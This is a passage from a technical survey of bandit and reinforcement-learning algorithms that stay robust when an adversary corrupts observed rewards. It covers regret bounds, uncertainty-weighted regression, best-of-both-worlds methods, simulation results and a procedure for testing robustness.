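Knowing C removes this problem because the learner can then explore enough for that corruption budget. Kim, Lee and Yun (2026) report in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* that when the mean reward is a linear function of d known features, the best possible regret with a known C is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithms. In their model the adversary sees both the chosen option and its reward before acting.

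*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for linear rewards that nearly matches the lower bounds whether or not C is known. When C is unknown and the adversary is strong, even an algorithm that matches the lower bound cannot have low regret for every C, because of the attack described above. For example, *Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) describes an earlier algorithm for linear rewards whose regret bound has an extra C² term when the adversary sees the learner's action and C is unknown. If T is a million rounds, C² exceeds T once C is above 1,000, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

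Even against a weaker adversary, not knowing C can make regret larger on clean data. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies a seller who posts a price to each buyer and learns only whether the buyer bought. An adversary may falsify this report in up to C rounds, and regret is the revenue the seller actually loses. If all buyers value the product equally, a seller who knows C can achieve regret of order C + log T. The paper proves that a seller who does not know C cannot guarantee regret of order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log²T, if the guarantee must hold for every C with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

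The proof compares a clean market, where buyers value the product at 1/2, with a corrupted one, where they value it at 1. In the clean market, every price above 1/2 loses a sale, so a seller with very low regret rarely tests these high prices. If the seller makes fewer than about log²T such tests in total, then at least one of about log T successive time intervals contains fewer than about log T of them. In the corrupted market, the adversary reports every sale at a high price as a refusal until that interval begins, then falsifies only a random selection of rounds within it. If that selection includes all the seller's tests in the interval, the seller does not learn that buyers would pay more and loses at least 1/2 in every round of the interval.

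If the adversary falsifies a tenth of the rounds in the interval, the probability that five tests all fall in falsified rounds is about 1 in 100,000. That is too high when T is a million and the allowed failure probability is 1/T, so the seller needs at least six tests in every interval. The number of tests per interval and the number of intervals both grow with log T, so the total number of tests grows with log²T. The proof does not require a strong adversary, because the adversary decides which rounds to attack before the seller draws its price.

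The proof relies on prices and exact valuations, so it does not settle whether bandit algorithms need the second logarithm, although the two logarithms in the bounds of BARBAR and BARBAT suggest that they might. In pricing, corruption is harmful even when C is known. The best regret without corruption is of order log log T, and Castiglioni and Stradi cite a proof that no algorithm can achieve C + log log T with corruption.

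### Questions to ask of a published bound

Two bounds that look alike can differ on any of these points, and the differences are often in the definitions rather than the theorem.

1. *Does regret count rewards before or after the adversary changed them?* If the corruption term is smaller than order C for every problem, the bound must concern rewards after corruption, and a reader who cares about true rewards should add 2C.

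2. *What does the adversary see, and what does C add up?* The bounds for BARBAR, BARBAT and Tsallis-INF do not apply if the adversary sees the arm before it acts. Ito's budget, like the one in the SAMBA analysis, counts only changes in each option's expected loss, so it can miss alterations that the definition of Lykouris and colleagues counts.

3. *What does the designer have to supply?* Besides C, this may include the number of rounds, the failure probability or, for SAMBA, a lower bound on the smallest gap. It is worth recomputing the bound with the input wrong by a factor of ten in each direction.

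4. *Does the proof need a unique best arm?* Ito's bounds for Hedge do, and when they appeared it was unknown whether the technique that had removed the assumption for Tsallis-INF would work there. Near ties need attention even without this assumption, because they inflate log T/Δ. For pseudo-regret, ΔT can replace that term. For single runs Lykouris and colleagues use √T instead, because chance alone can make two nearly equal arms differ by that much.

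5. *How large is the bound with its constants at the intended K, T and Δ?* Two comparisons are quick to make. One is with the loss from always choosing a wrong arm, which is 100,000 in the example. The other is with Exp3's √(2KT ln K), or 6,790, plus 2C if true rewards matter. A bound above both is no reason to choose the algorithm at that scale, though the algorithm may still do well in practice. When a paper gives only the order of growth, the constants are sometimes recoverable from the proof, as they are for BARBAR.

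6. *Is the bound an average, or does it hold for single runs?* A company that runs thousands of small separate tests can rely on an average, since good and bad runs offset each other in its total. A platform that trains one recommender for a year needs a high-probability bound. The failure probability δ matters there too. If the algorithm takes δ as an input, as BARBAR does, the designer has to choose it before the run, and a smaller δ means more exploration on clean data.

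## Corruption when rewards depend on context, features or state

The algorithms described so far learn about each arm separately, so a click on one ad gives them no information about another. Learning this way is impractical for a shop with a hundred thousand products, and it ignores differences in visitors' tastes. A learner can instead describe each arm by a few known numbers and estimate how they affect the reward. It then needs far less data, but a false reward on one arm also distorts its estimates for others.

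### Linear and contextual bandits

In a *linear bandit*, each arm has a list x of d known numerical features, and its mean reward is the weighted sum ⟨θ, x⟩ = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d. The weights θ are unknown and the same for all arms. A film service with ten features per film has ten weights to learn, whether it offers a hundred films or a million. The ordinary bandit is the special case with d = K in which each arm has a feature of its own.

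In a *linear contextual bandit*, the available arms change from round to round, so the features may describe an ad and a visitor together, such as whether a sports ad would reach a sports fan. Regret compares the learner with the best available arm in each round, which is a harder standard than the best single arm over all rounds.

The standard algorithm is OFUL, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proposed in 2011. It extends UCB to features:

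1. It estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty λ on large weights.
2. It keeps a d × d matrix Σ, equal to λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over all arms played so far. This matrix records how much data the learner has in each direction.
3. For each available arm it computes the *uncertainty* u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).
4. It plays the arm with the highest estimated reward plus β·u(x).

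In the ordinary bandit, an arm's uncertainty after n plays is about 1/√n, so OFUL reduces to UCB. On clean data, a β of order √d is enough, up to logarithmic factors, and the regret is of order d√T.

OFUL is also as vulnerable to corruption as UCB. Garcelon and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can make a linear contextual algorithm choose a target arm in nearly every round, with total corruption that grows only with log T. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) explains that elimination doesn't solve this problem because it needs a fixed list of arms, and in a contextual problem the list changes every round and may be infinite.

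### One altered reward in a rarely explored direction

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the learner has played the arm (1, 0) 9,999 times. The matrix Σ then has 10,000 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty of (1, 0) is 0.01, and that of the unplayed arm (0, 1) is 1. If the learner plays (1, 0) next and the adversary raises the reward by 1, the estimate of θ₁ rises by about 0.0001. If the learner plays (0, 1) instead, the same corruption raises the estimate of θ₂ by 0.5. One unit of the adversary's budget therefore shifts the estimate about 5,000 times as much, and the error affects the estimated reward of every arm that has the second feature.

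Enlarging β can protect OFUL from corruption, but He et al. explain why this greatly increases the regret bound. β is a single number for all directions, so it has to allow for an adversary that used its whole budget where the learner had the least data. A safe β is then of order √d + C. The regret is at most of order β times the total uncertainty of the arms played, which is of order √(dT), so corruption adds C√(dT) to the bound. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 1,000, this term is about 3.2 million, but a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 can lose at most one million. Widened elimination avoids this problem by giving each arm its own allowance of C/n, where n is the number of times the arm has been played. With an enlarged β, the allowance is C/√n, which shrinks much more slowly.

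*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* solves the corruption problem for a fixed, finite set of arms. In each phase, its algorithm plays a well-chosen subset of arms often enough to sample every direction of the feature space well. A contextual learner can't do this because the arms it needs to repeat may not be available again.

### Weighting observations by their uncertainty

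The algorithm of He and colleagues, CW-OFUL, leaves the choice of arm as it is and changes the regression. When the learner plays an arm with uncertainty u, it gives the observed reward the weight

w = min{1, α/u}

and keeps that weight for the rest of the run. Every later regression multiplies the squared error of this observation by w, and Σ grows by w·xxᵀ instead of xxᵀ. If the noise in the rewards is of size 1, α is about √d/C. The learner doesn't try to detect which rewards are false. It only limits how much any one of them can matter.

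The table repeats the two-feature example with C = 100, so that α is about 0.014.

| | Arm (1, 0), after 9,999 plays | Arm (0, 1), never played |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, ordinary regression | 0.01 | 1 |
| Effect of changing the next reward by 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty, weighted regression | 0.014 | 1 |
| Weight of the next observation | 1 | 0.014 |
| Effect of changing the next reward by 1 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |

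The disadvantage is that the learner gains less information from each play in a new direction. It needs about 1,270 plays to bring the uncertainty of (0, 1) down to 0.1, compared with 99 in ordinary regression. But if the adversary then changes the last 100 rewards by 1 each, the estimate of θ₂ moves by only about 0.14. In ordinary regression, the adversary could change all 99 rewards and move the estimate by 0.99. For u above α, reaching an uncertainty of u takes about 2/(αu) plays. Detecting a gap of Δ therefore takes order C/Δ plays, as in widened elimination.

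The proof of the regret bound has two steps, and the first shows that β can stay at order √d. On the scale that β uses, a change of size c to one reward moves the estimate by at most |c|·w·u, which is at most α|c|. This bound continues to hold because the uncertainty of a past arm only falls as more data arrive. The whole corruption budget therefore moves the estimate by at most αC = √d, which is no more than chance variation does.

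The second step adds up the uncertainties of the arms played. In rounds with full weight the total is of order √(dT), as in OFUL. In the other rounds w = α/u, so u = w·u²/α. A standard lemma bounds the sum of w·u² by order d, up to logarithms, because each play reduces the uncertainty that it counts. The uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to at most order d/α, or √d·C. Multiplying both totals by √d gives a regret of order

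d√T + dC

on the true rewards, with high probability and against a strong adversary. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 1,000, both terms are 10,000. Neither can be smaller in general, apart from logarithms. If the best available arm always leads every inferior one by at least Δ, He and colleagues also obtain d²/Δ + dC.

The designer has to supply a value C̄ for C. If C̄ is at least C, the regret is of order d√T + dC̄, and if it is smaller, the regret can be linear in T. Setting C̄ = √T keeps the clean rate of d√T for every C up to √T, which is 1,000 in a million rounds. For larger C, this choice gives no guarantee, and no algorithm with the best clean rate can have one against a strong adversary.

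The same bound applies when the linear model is slightly wrong. Real click rates, for example, are never exactly linear in the features. If the model is off by at most ε for every arm, the learner can treat the errors as corruption with C = εT. An error of 0.01 over a million rounds gives C = 10,000, and with ten features the dC term is 100,000. Algorithms designed for model error reduce this term to √d·εT, about 32,000 here. He et al. left open whether one algorithm can achieve the best rate for both corruption and model error.

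A weak adversary, which must commit to its changes before the learner draws an arm, does less harm. According to Di and Gu, an algorithm that Haolin Liu and colleagues published in 2024 for a fixed list of arms has regret of order d√T + √d·C against such an adversary, where C adds up the largest change in each round. With ten features (d = 10), this lowers the corruption term from 10C to about 3.2C.

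### Nonlinear rewards and heavy-tailed noise

A linear model can predict click rates below 0 or above 1. *Generalized linear bandits* avoid this by passing the weighted sum through a fixed curve μ, so that the mean reward is μ(⟨θ, x⟩). For clicks, μ is usually the logistic curve, whose slope at a click rate of p is p(1 − p). At low click rates the curve is nearly flat, so clicks contain little information about θ. Bounds in this area depend on κ, which is one over the smallest slope across all plausible arms and weights. If the lowest plausible click rate is 1%, κ is about 101.

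*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) carried the weights over to nonlinear models. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, its regret for generalized linear rewards is of order dκ√T + dκ²C. Their own algorithm from 2026, which also needs C, replaces κ√T by the slope that matters, the one at the best arm in each round. For single clicks its regret is of order

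d√(Σ_t slope at the best arm) + d²κ + d(1 + κ)C

Suppose there are two features and a million views, and the best ad always has a click rate of 2%. The first term is then about 280, while dκ√T is about 202,000. Corruption still has a large effect, since the last term adds about 204 per unit of C and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss of 10,000 clicks once C reaches about 46. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound of order dC, which leaves a gap of a factor of κ.

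Their weights also handle observations that differ in precision. A platform may report the average click rate over n views as one observation. Ordinary estimation gives a batch of 10,000 views 10,000 times the weight of a single view, which is appropriate if the report is accurate but dangerous if it has been falsified. Kim and colleagues cap the weight at α/u, where u measures uncertainty using the slopes of the curve, so a large claimed batch size gives a falsified report no extra influence. They assume that the platform knows the true batch sizes.

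Rewards such as the amount a customer spends can have occasional enormous values, so that their variance is infinite. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, assume only that the average of |noise|^q is finite for some q between 1 and 2. For noise of constant scale, their regret is of order

d·T^{1/q} + d·T^{(2−q)/(2q)}·C

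With q = 2 (finite variance), this is again d√T + dC. With q = 1.4 and a million rounds, T^{1/q} is about 19,300 instead of 1,000, and each unit of corruption adds about 19 times as much as with q = 2.

The algorithm replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, to limit the effect of any single extreme reward on the estimate. It also divides each error by a scale that grows with √(C·u). Squaring the scaled error gives each observation a weight proportional to √d/(C·u), the same form as in CW-OFUL. Each update takes a fixed amount of computation, whereas an earlier method for q = 2 refits all past data in every round.

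In simulations with ten features, 20 random arms per round and 5,000 rounds, an adversary flipped the sign of the mean reward until it had used a budget of 100. With finite variance, the new method and the earlier one had similar regret. With q = 1.4, the earlier method's regret grew almost in proportion to T even without corruption, while the new method's regret grew more slowly with or without corruption. Tani and Futami say their algorithm needs no prior knowledge of C, but their theorem for unknown C uses an upper bound on C in its place, and the regret grows with that bound.

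### Adversarial linear rewards and a strong adversary

In the models above, the weights θ stay fixed. Di and Gu let one adversary choose new weights in every round while a strong adversary alters the reward that the learner observes. The K arms are fixed, the learner knows C and T, and regret compares the learner's true rewards with those of the best single arm. The alteration can't be treated as another change in the weights because it depends on which arm the learner drew and isn't included in the regret.

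Learners for adversarial linear rewards adapt importance weighting to arms with shared features. If the learner draws arm j with probability p_j and observes y, it estimates the reward of every arm i as x_iᵀG⁻¹x_j·y, where G is the average of xxᵀ under its own probabilities. When x_j is orthogonal to the other arms' feature vectors, the estimate for arm j is y/p_j, as in ordinary importance weighting. A strong adversary that waits until a rarely drawn arm is chosen therefore has the same advantage as in a bandit without features.

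Di and Gu's algorithm, CRW-FTRL, assigns each arm i a radius r_i. It divides each observation by the radius of the arm drawn and adjusts G so that the estimates stay correct on average. It chooses the radii so that a change of c in the observed reward moves arm i's estimate by at most 3r_i|c|, whichever arm the learner drew.

The radius of a rare arm can still be about 1/p_i, so the individual shifts need not get smaller. But the learner knows a limit for each arm in advance, and the radii never decrease. Over the whole run, corruption can lower the estimated total of arm i by at most 3C times its final radius. The penalty in follow-the-regularised-leader includes a bonus for arm i at least this large. If the adversary lowers an arm's estimated total, the arm's probability falls, its radius and bonus grow, and the learner keeps trying it.

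The bonus could make the learner play bad arms too often, but it grows only for arms the learner rarely plays. Suppose an arm shares its direction with no other arm, so its radius is about 1/p, where p is the probability of playing it. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the radius rises from 10 to 100 and the corruption part of the bonus grows by 270C. Each increase adds regret only in proportion to the arm's current probability, so the total added regret is about 3C·ln 10, or 7C. Over d directions and the full range of probabilities, the bonuses add regret of order dC·log T.

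With high probability, the new method's regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, by Haolin Liu and colleagues, was √(d³T) + dC. For infinitely many arms, the new method gives d√T + dC. With ten features and a million rounds, this lowers the term that doesn't depend on corruption from about 31,600 to 10,000. However, this rate requires replacing the infinite set with a grid whose size grows exponentially with d, so no efficient algorithm is known to achieve it.

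The theorem's constants are far too large for practical use. With ten features, 11 arms, a million rounds and a failure probability of 0.01, the bound on the part of the regret that doesn't depend on corruption is about 1.8 million. Rewards between −1 and 1 already limit the total regret to at most 2 million. Each unit of corruption adds about 1,100 to the bound. The theorem establishes how regret grows, but a designer would have to tune the algorithm by experiment.

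### Best-of-both-worlds guarantees for linear bandits

For separate arms, the best logarithmic rate is Σ log T/Δ. For linear bandits it is c*·log T, where c* is the least regret a learner must incur to collect enough data to distinguish every inferior arm from the best one. c* can be much smaller than one over the smallest gap, because a clearly inferior arm may be the most informative one to pull.

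Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and there are three arms:

- Arm 1 is (1, 0) and has a mean reward of 1.
- Arm 2 is (0.99, 0.02) and has a mean reward of 0.99.
- Arm 3 is (0, 1) and has a mean reward of 0.

Arm 2 would be the best arm if θ₂ were above 0.5. By the definition of c*, ruling this out by playing only arm 2 takes 20,000·log T plays that lose 0.01 each, for a regret of 200·log T. Playing arm 3 measures θ₂ directly, so it takes only 8·log T plays that lose 1 each, for a regret of 8·log T.

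In 2021 Chung-Wei Lee and colleagues gave the first algorithm with a rate based on c* for random rewards and a √T rate for adversarial ones. Like SAO, it tests the data and switches methods. Algorithms based only on follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL) avoided the switch, but their rate for random rewards was typically d·log K·log T/Δ or worse, where Δ is the smallest gap. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) gives an FTRL algorithm with a rate based on c* instead. For K arms, its regret on random rewards is of order c*·log K·log T, plus a term that depends on the problem but not on T. Its regret on adversarial rewards is of order √(dT log K).

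In each round, the algorithm first computes the usual exponential weights from its estimates. It then chooses the sampling probabilities with the lowest estimated loss among those that keep the estimates accurate enough. The closer an arm is to the leader, the more accurate its estimate must be, so arms far behind need few plays. This allows the learner in the example to play arm 3 a few times and arm 2 almost never.

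Zhao and Tan also study random rewards when an adversary changes the weights, shifting any arm's mean by at most C in total. Regret counts the observed rewards. Corruption adds a term of order √C, as with Tsallis-INF, but multiplied by √(d log K) and by Δ^(−129/256), or nearly 1/√Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. They had asked whether the term could be √(c*·C), but it cannot in general. For a family of problems with constant c* and arbitrarily small Δ, every algorithm has regret of order √(C/Δ) under some corruption, unless √T is smaller, so a problem that is easy to learn from clean data can still be sensitive to corruption. With Δ = 0.01 and C = 1,000, √(C/Δ) is about 316.

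When there are infinitely many arms, the gaps can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the shape of the set of arms matters. Zhao and Tan call a problem *sharp* if every arm's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best arm. For example, the problem is sharp if the arms fill a square, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the best arm is the top right corner. Moving 0.1 from that corner along an edge loses 0.05, and moving 0.01 loses 0.005. The problem is not sharp if the arms lie on the unit circle and the weights are (1, 0). Moving 0.1 from the best arm then loses about 0.005, and moving 0.01 loses only about 0.00005, so the adversary can hide the gaps of nearby arms with very little corruption.

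For sharp problems, a second algorithm has logarithmic regret plus a corruption term of order √C·log C, and its regret on adversarial rewards is of order d√T log T. For problems that are not sharp, no algorithm can achieve a corruption term of order √C in general. Zhao and Tan construct a fixed two-dimensional problem in which every algorithm has regret of at least order min{C^{4/3}/T^{1/3}, T^{1/3}}. With a million rounds and C = 1,000, this expression equals 100, while √C is about 32. Someone who tunes a continuous quantity, such as a mixture of ingredients, should check whether the best choice is likely to be at a corner before relying on a √C guarantee. All of these results assume a unique best arm, and a bound in true rewards needs an additional term of order C.

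### Choosing among guesses for the corruption

CW-OFUL needs a value for C, and a wrong value can increase its regret. Against a weak adversary, a 2022 method by Wei, Dann and Zimmert removes this requirement for a wide class of algorithms. It treats the guess for C as a choice between models. The learner keeps about log₂ T copies of the same algorithm, each with a different guess (1, 2, 4 and so on). As in multi-layer elimination, it chooses at random which copy picks the next arm.

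The learner then compares the copies' average rewards. A copy whose guess is high enough has a known regret bound, so its average reward can fall short of any other copy's only by that bound plus chance variation. If a copy falls short by more, its guess must be too low, and the learner drops it. A copy with a low guess does no harm as long as its average reward matches the others', so the learner never has to measure the corruption.

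The comparison is fair only if the adversary cannot single out a copy. A weak adversary cannot, just as it cannot target the slow copy in the fast-slow algorithm. A strong adversary could lower one good copy's rewards until the learner dropped it.

The result depends on the algorithm that the copies run. He and colleagues report that Wei, Dann and Zimmert's version with the optimal dependence on C and T had regret of order d^{4.5}√T + d⁴C and needed an impractical amount of computation. In Wei, Dann and Zimmert's faster version, corruption entered as √(T·Σc²), where c is the change in each round. If the adversary changes 1,000 rewards by 1 each over a million rounds, this term is about 31,600, while C is 1,000. He and colleagues point out that copies of CW-OFUL give regret of order d√T + dC without knowledge of C, where C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm.

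### Decisions over several steps

In *reinforcement learning*, an action affects the situation the learner faces next. The usual model is an episodic Markov decision process, in which each episode has L steps. At each step the learner is in one of S states, picks one of A actions and incurs a loss, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a tutoring program, for example, the state could be the pupil's current level and the action the next exercise. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and regret compares the learner with the best policy over T episodes.

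When rewards depend on state and the learner knows the transition probabilities, the problem is a linear bandit. Each policy is an arm, and its features are its probabilities of visiting each state-action pair. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 features and about a million policies. Running a bandit algorithm directly on the policies quickly becomes impractical, so algorithms in this area work with the visit probabilities instead.

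An adversary can falsify the rewards, as in a bandit problem, or the transitions between states. In the tutoring example, it could record a pupil as having moved to the wrong level. False transitions can do more damage, because the learner uses them to predict all later states and rewards. Suppose the learner has tried an action 1,000 times, and the two possible next states differ by 1 in reward at each of the four remaining steps. Falsifying 50 transitions moves the estimated probability by 0.05 and the estimated value of the action by 0.2. Changing 50 rewards by 1 moves the estimated value by only 0.05.

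Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and Sun gave the first algorithms for corruption of both rewards and transitions. Wei, Dann and Zimmert then applied their model selection method to the problem. For finitely many states and actions, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the numbers of states, actions and steps, their regret is of order min{1/Δ, √T} + C without knowledge of C. Here Δ is the gap between the best and the second-best policy. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they have an efficient algorithm with regret of order √((1 + C)T) and an inefficient one with √T + C. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* extends uncertainty weighting to nonlinear models of this kind.

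In 2023 Tiancheng Jin and colleagues studied the case where losses are fully adversarial and an adversary also corrupts the transitions by a limited total amount. Their algorithm's regret is of order √T plus that amount.

Often the learner sees a single result for a whole sequence of steps instead of a reward for each step, such as a test score at the end of a course or the outcome of a series of treatments. Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*. The learner sees the states and actions of each episode but only the total loss, which lies between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities are fixed, and the adversary can affect only the losses.

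To work out which steps caused a bad total loss, the learner can compare the average total loss over episodes in which it took a given action in a given state with the average over all episodes that passed through that state. Earlier events in the episode affect both averages equally, so they cancel in the difference. For example, if pupils who struggled and repeated a lesson ended with an average loss of 0.3, and all pupils who struggled ended with 0.5, repeating the lesson is better by 0.2 than what the learner usually does. Importance weighting corrects for how often the learner visits each state and takes each action. Ito and colleagues show that replacing the actual losses with these differences changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

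With known transitions, one version of the algorithm has regret of order Σ log T/Δ on random losses, where the sum runs over the inferior actions in each state, and of order √(SALT log T) on adversarial losses. For S = 10 states, A = 4 actions (3 of them inferior in each state), gaps of Δ = 0.1, L = 5 steps and T = one million episodes, these are about 4,150 and 52,600. With unknown transitions, the algorithm still has a guarantee for both cases, but its regret on random losses grows with log²T and with larger powers of S, A and L. On adversarial losses its regret is of order √((A + L)S²ALT), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 134,000 in the same example.

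If U is the bound for random losses, corruption raises it to order U + √(UC). In the example with known transitions, C = 1,000 adds about 2,000 to the bound. As with Tsallis-INF, the bound concerns observed losses, and the proof assumes that the adversary fixes the losses before the episode begins. An attacker who reads the record of a finished episode and then edits its score is a strong adversary, so the guarantee does not apply. Such an edit can do more damage than a false reward for one step, because the learner uses the same score to judge every action in the episode.

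## Testing robustness in simulation

Over a million page views, many of the proven bounds exceed the maximum possible regret, so they cannot help a designer choose between algorithms. Simulations can, because the experimenter sets the true mean rewards and can compute regret exactly. The results depend heavily on the attack, the horizon and the constants.

### Tsallis-INF and the failure of Thompson sampling

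Zimmert and Seldin compared Tsallis-INF with UCB1, Thompson sampling, Exp3, EXP3++ and Wei and Luo's log-barrier method. They ran two versions of Tsallis-INF, one with ordinary importance weighting and one with a loss estimate that subtracts 1/2 to reduce variance. They ran each experiment for ten million rounds and repeated it 100 times. They measured regret by adding up the gaps of the arms played, and plotted it with a band of two standard deviations.

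The first experiment used random rewards, with mean (1 + Δ)/2 for the best arm and (1 − Δ)/2 for all others, and varied the number of arms and the gap Δ. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by the low-variance version of Tsallis-INF and then by the ordinary version. UCB1, Exp3 and EXP3++ performed about equally, with noticeably higher regret. Zimmert and Seldin ruled out the log-barrier method for practical use because its constants were too large.

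They claim this ranking only for means near 1/2, and click rates are usually much lower. For two ads with click rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the Lai–Robbins bound is about 3.2 log T, compared with 50 log T for rates near 1/2 with the same gap. An algorithm that exploits the low variance of rare clicks could therefore lead by more than it does in these plots.

The second experiment used Wei and Luo's model, in which the gaps between the arms' mean rewards stay fixed while the means change. The best arm's mean reward was 1 and the others' 1 − Δ in some phases; in the rest, they were Δ and 0. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the last. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret. The shifts hardly affected the other algorithms, all of which use importance weighting. As far as Zimmert and Seldin knew, this was the first clear evidence that Thompson sampling is unsuitable for adversarial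 rewards.

A calculation with Δ = 0.1 suggests how the failure happens. Suppose the learner comes to favour an inferior arm early on. That arm's average reward rises and falls with the phases. It is lowest, at 0.35, at the end of a low phase, when the reward has been 0.9 in about 38% of the rounds so far and 0 in the rest. The learner tries the best arm again only around these times, when the inferior arm's average is low enough, and the best arm's reward is then 0.1. The learner's average for the best arm therefore comes mostly from low phases and drifts towards 0.1, while the inferior arm's average never falls below 0.35. The learner stays with the inferior arm and loses 0.1 in nearly every round.

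This environment has a corruption budget of zero, and its schedule does not react to the learner. It therefore tests robustness to changing means but not how regret grows with C.

### SAMBA under four corruption schedules

Liu and colleagues did vary C. They used nine arms with means 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, a horizon of 100,000 rounds and corruption levels up to 5,000. SAMBA, with a step size of 0.05, competed against the fast-slow algorithm, BARBAR, CBARBAR and an online mirror descent method (OMD). The corruption came in one of four patterns:

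- in consecutive rounds from the start
- in every second round from the start
- in consecutive rounds from round 25,000
- in random rounds among the first 10,000

Each algorithm was run 100 times per experiment, except OMD, which was too slow. SAMBA had the lowest regret in most settings, though its lead shrank as C grew. BARBAR's regret jumped after the burst at round 25,000, while SAMBA recovered quickly.

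They also varied the number of arms, with means spread uniformly between 0 and 1, C = 3,000 and the burst at round 25,000. The table gives the mean regret.

| Algorithm | 6 arms | 8 arms | 10 arms | 15 arms | 20 arms | 30 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMBA | 630 | 884 | 1,055 | 1,723 | 2,947 | 3,534 |
| Fast-slow | 1,474 | 2,265 | 3,520 | 7,956 | 10,269 | 12,661 |
| BARBAR | 2,011 | 8,814 | 3,599 | 4,801 | 8,675 | 10,696 |
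| CBARBAR | 4,189 | 6,901 | 6,285 | 11,874 | 12,668 | 14,644 |
| OMD | 2,038 | 2,840 | 3,323 | 4,576 | 8,460 | 10,189 |

Liu and colleagues interpret these figures as growing roughly linearly with the number of arms. BARBAR is an exception, since its regret is more than twice as high with eight arms as with ten. The cause may be their implementation, which fixed the number of plays in advance and played the inferior arms together instead of drawing an arm at random in every round. A burst of corruption could therefore fall mostly on one arm, and which arm it hit would depend on the number of arms.

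The attacks were also far from the worst possible. SAMBA's regret with ten arms is 1,055, about a third of the corruption. A *blanking attack*, which replaces every reward with 1/2 for the first 6,000 rounds, also uses a budget of 3,000 and gives the learner no information about the arms. If the means are evenly spaced and the arms are in random order, any learner's regret averages 0.5 per round, or 3,000 in total. The attack requires no knowledge of the algorithm.

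### A linear example

Tani and Futami's sign-flipping experiment on linear contextual bandits tested a single early attack, whose budget lasts for only roughly the first 100 to 200 of the 5,000 rounds. The paper reports regret only as curves averaged over ten runs, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not the sizes of the regret.

For heavy-tailed noise, Tani and Futami used a Pareto distribution with shape 1.5 and minimum 1. This distribution has a mean of 3, but their model assumes zero-mean noise, and they do not mention subtracting the mean. Without that step, rewards would be 3 too high on average, a shift that a linear model without a constant term cannot represent.

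### A test procedure

The steps below use the running example of ten ads, a million views and gaps of 0.1.

1. *Fix the regret measure.* Choose true-reward or observed-reward regret before running anything, and record both. Observed-reward regret needs the altered rewards of all ten ads in every round.
2. *Run every algorithm on clean data.* Include a learner that picks ads at random, which loses 90,000 clicks, and a standard algorithm such as UCB. Robustness that raises clean regret from 7,700 to 34,300, as in widened elimination with an assumed bound of 1,000, is a cost that the report of the test should show.
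3. *Sweep C on a logarithmic scale.* Levels of 100, 300, 1,000 and so on up to 100,000 cover the range from negligible corruption to enough to hide the best ad's lead in every round. Subtract the clean regret and plot the rest against C with both axes logarithmic. A term of order C then has slope 1 and a term of order √C has slope 1/2. A range from 1,000 to 5,000 is too narrow to separate the two reliably.
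4. *Vary the timing.* Place the same budget in the opening rounds, after the learner has settled on an ad, and wherever an adaptive adversary chooses. A weak adaptive adversary sees the learner's probabilities and could, for example, wait until the best ad's probability exceeds 0.9 before hiding its clicks. Add the blanking attack as a minimum standard, and test a strong adversary separately if someone could edit the records.
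5. *Use many random seeds.* If one run in a hundred goes badly wrong, 100 runs miss the problem altogether with probability 37%, and 300 runs with probability 5%.
6. *Report the spread.* Suppose 99 runs lose 1,000 clicks and one loses 100,000. The mean is 1,990 and the standard deviation about 9,850, which describe neither kind of run. The median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the worst run describe the risk better.

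An attack on plain elimination can work only if it comes before the algorithm has eliminated the inferior ads, but a late attack on BARBAR can work as well as an early one if it covers enough of a phase.

### How a test can mislead

Each algorithm needs to be tested with an attack designed to exploit its own weaknesses, because an attack designed for one algorithm can be harmless to another. Plain elimination drops the best ad if an adversary hides that ad's clicks in its first 570 or so showings. Hiding the same ad's clicks in the first 570 rounds of BARBAR, with λ set to 48, uses the same 285 units of corruption but changes nothing. Those rounds cover BARBAR's first phase and a small part of its second, when every estimated gap is still at its floor. An attack on its fourth phase does raise its loss.

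A short horizon can make an algorithm look perfectly robust. With the constants given in its paper, BARBAR loses 90,000 clicks over a million views whether the corruption level C is 0 or 1,000. A plot of the extra regret caused by corruption would be flat at zero, as it would for a learner that picks ads at random.

BARBAT has the same problem. The earlier version of Hu and Chen's paper contains proofs but no simulations, and with its printed constants BARBAT would perform poorly on the nine-arm problem that Liu and colleagues used. The first phase would take about 34,800 of the 100,000 rounds and play all arms equally. The second would need 153,700 rounds and still favour the best arm only slightly. The regret would be about 36,000, compared with 40,000 for random choice, so such a test would provide almost no information about how BARBAT handles corruption.

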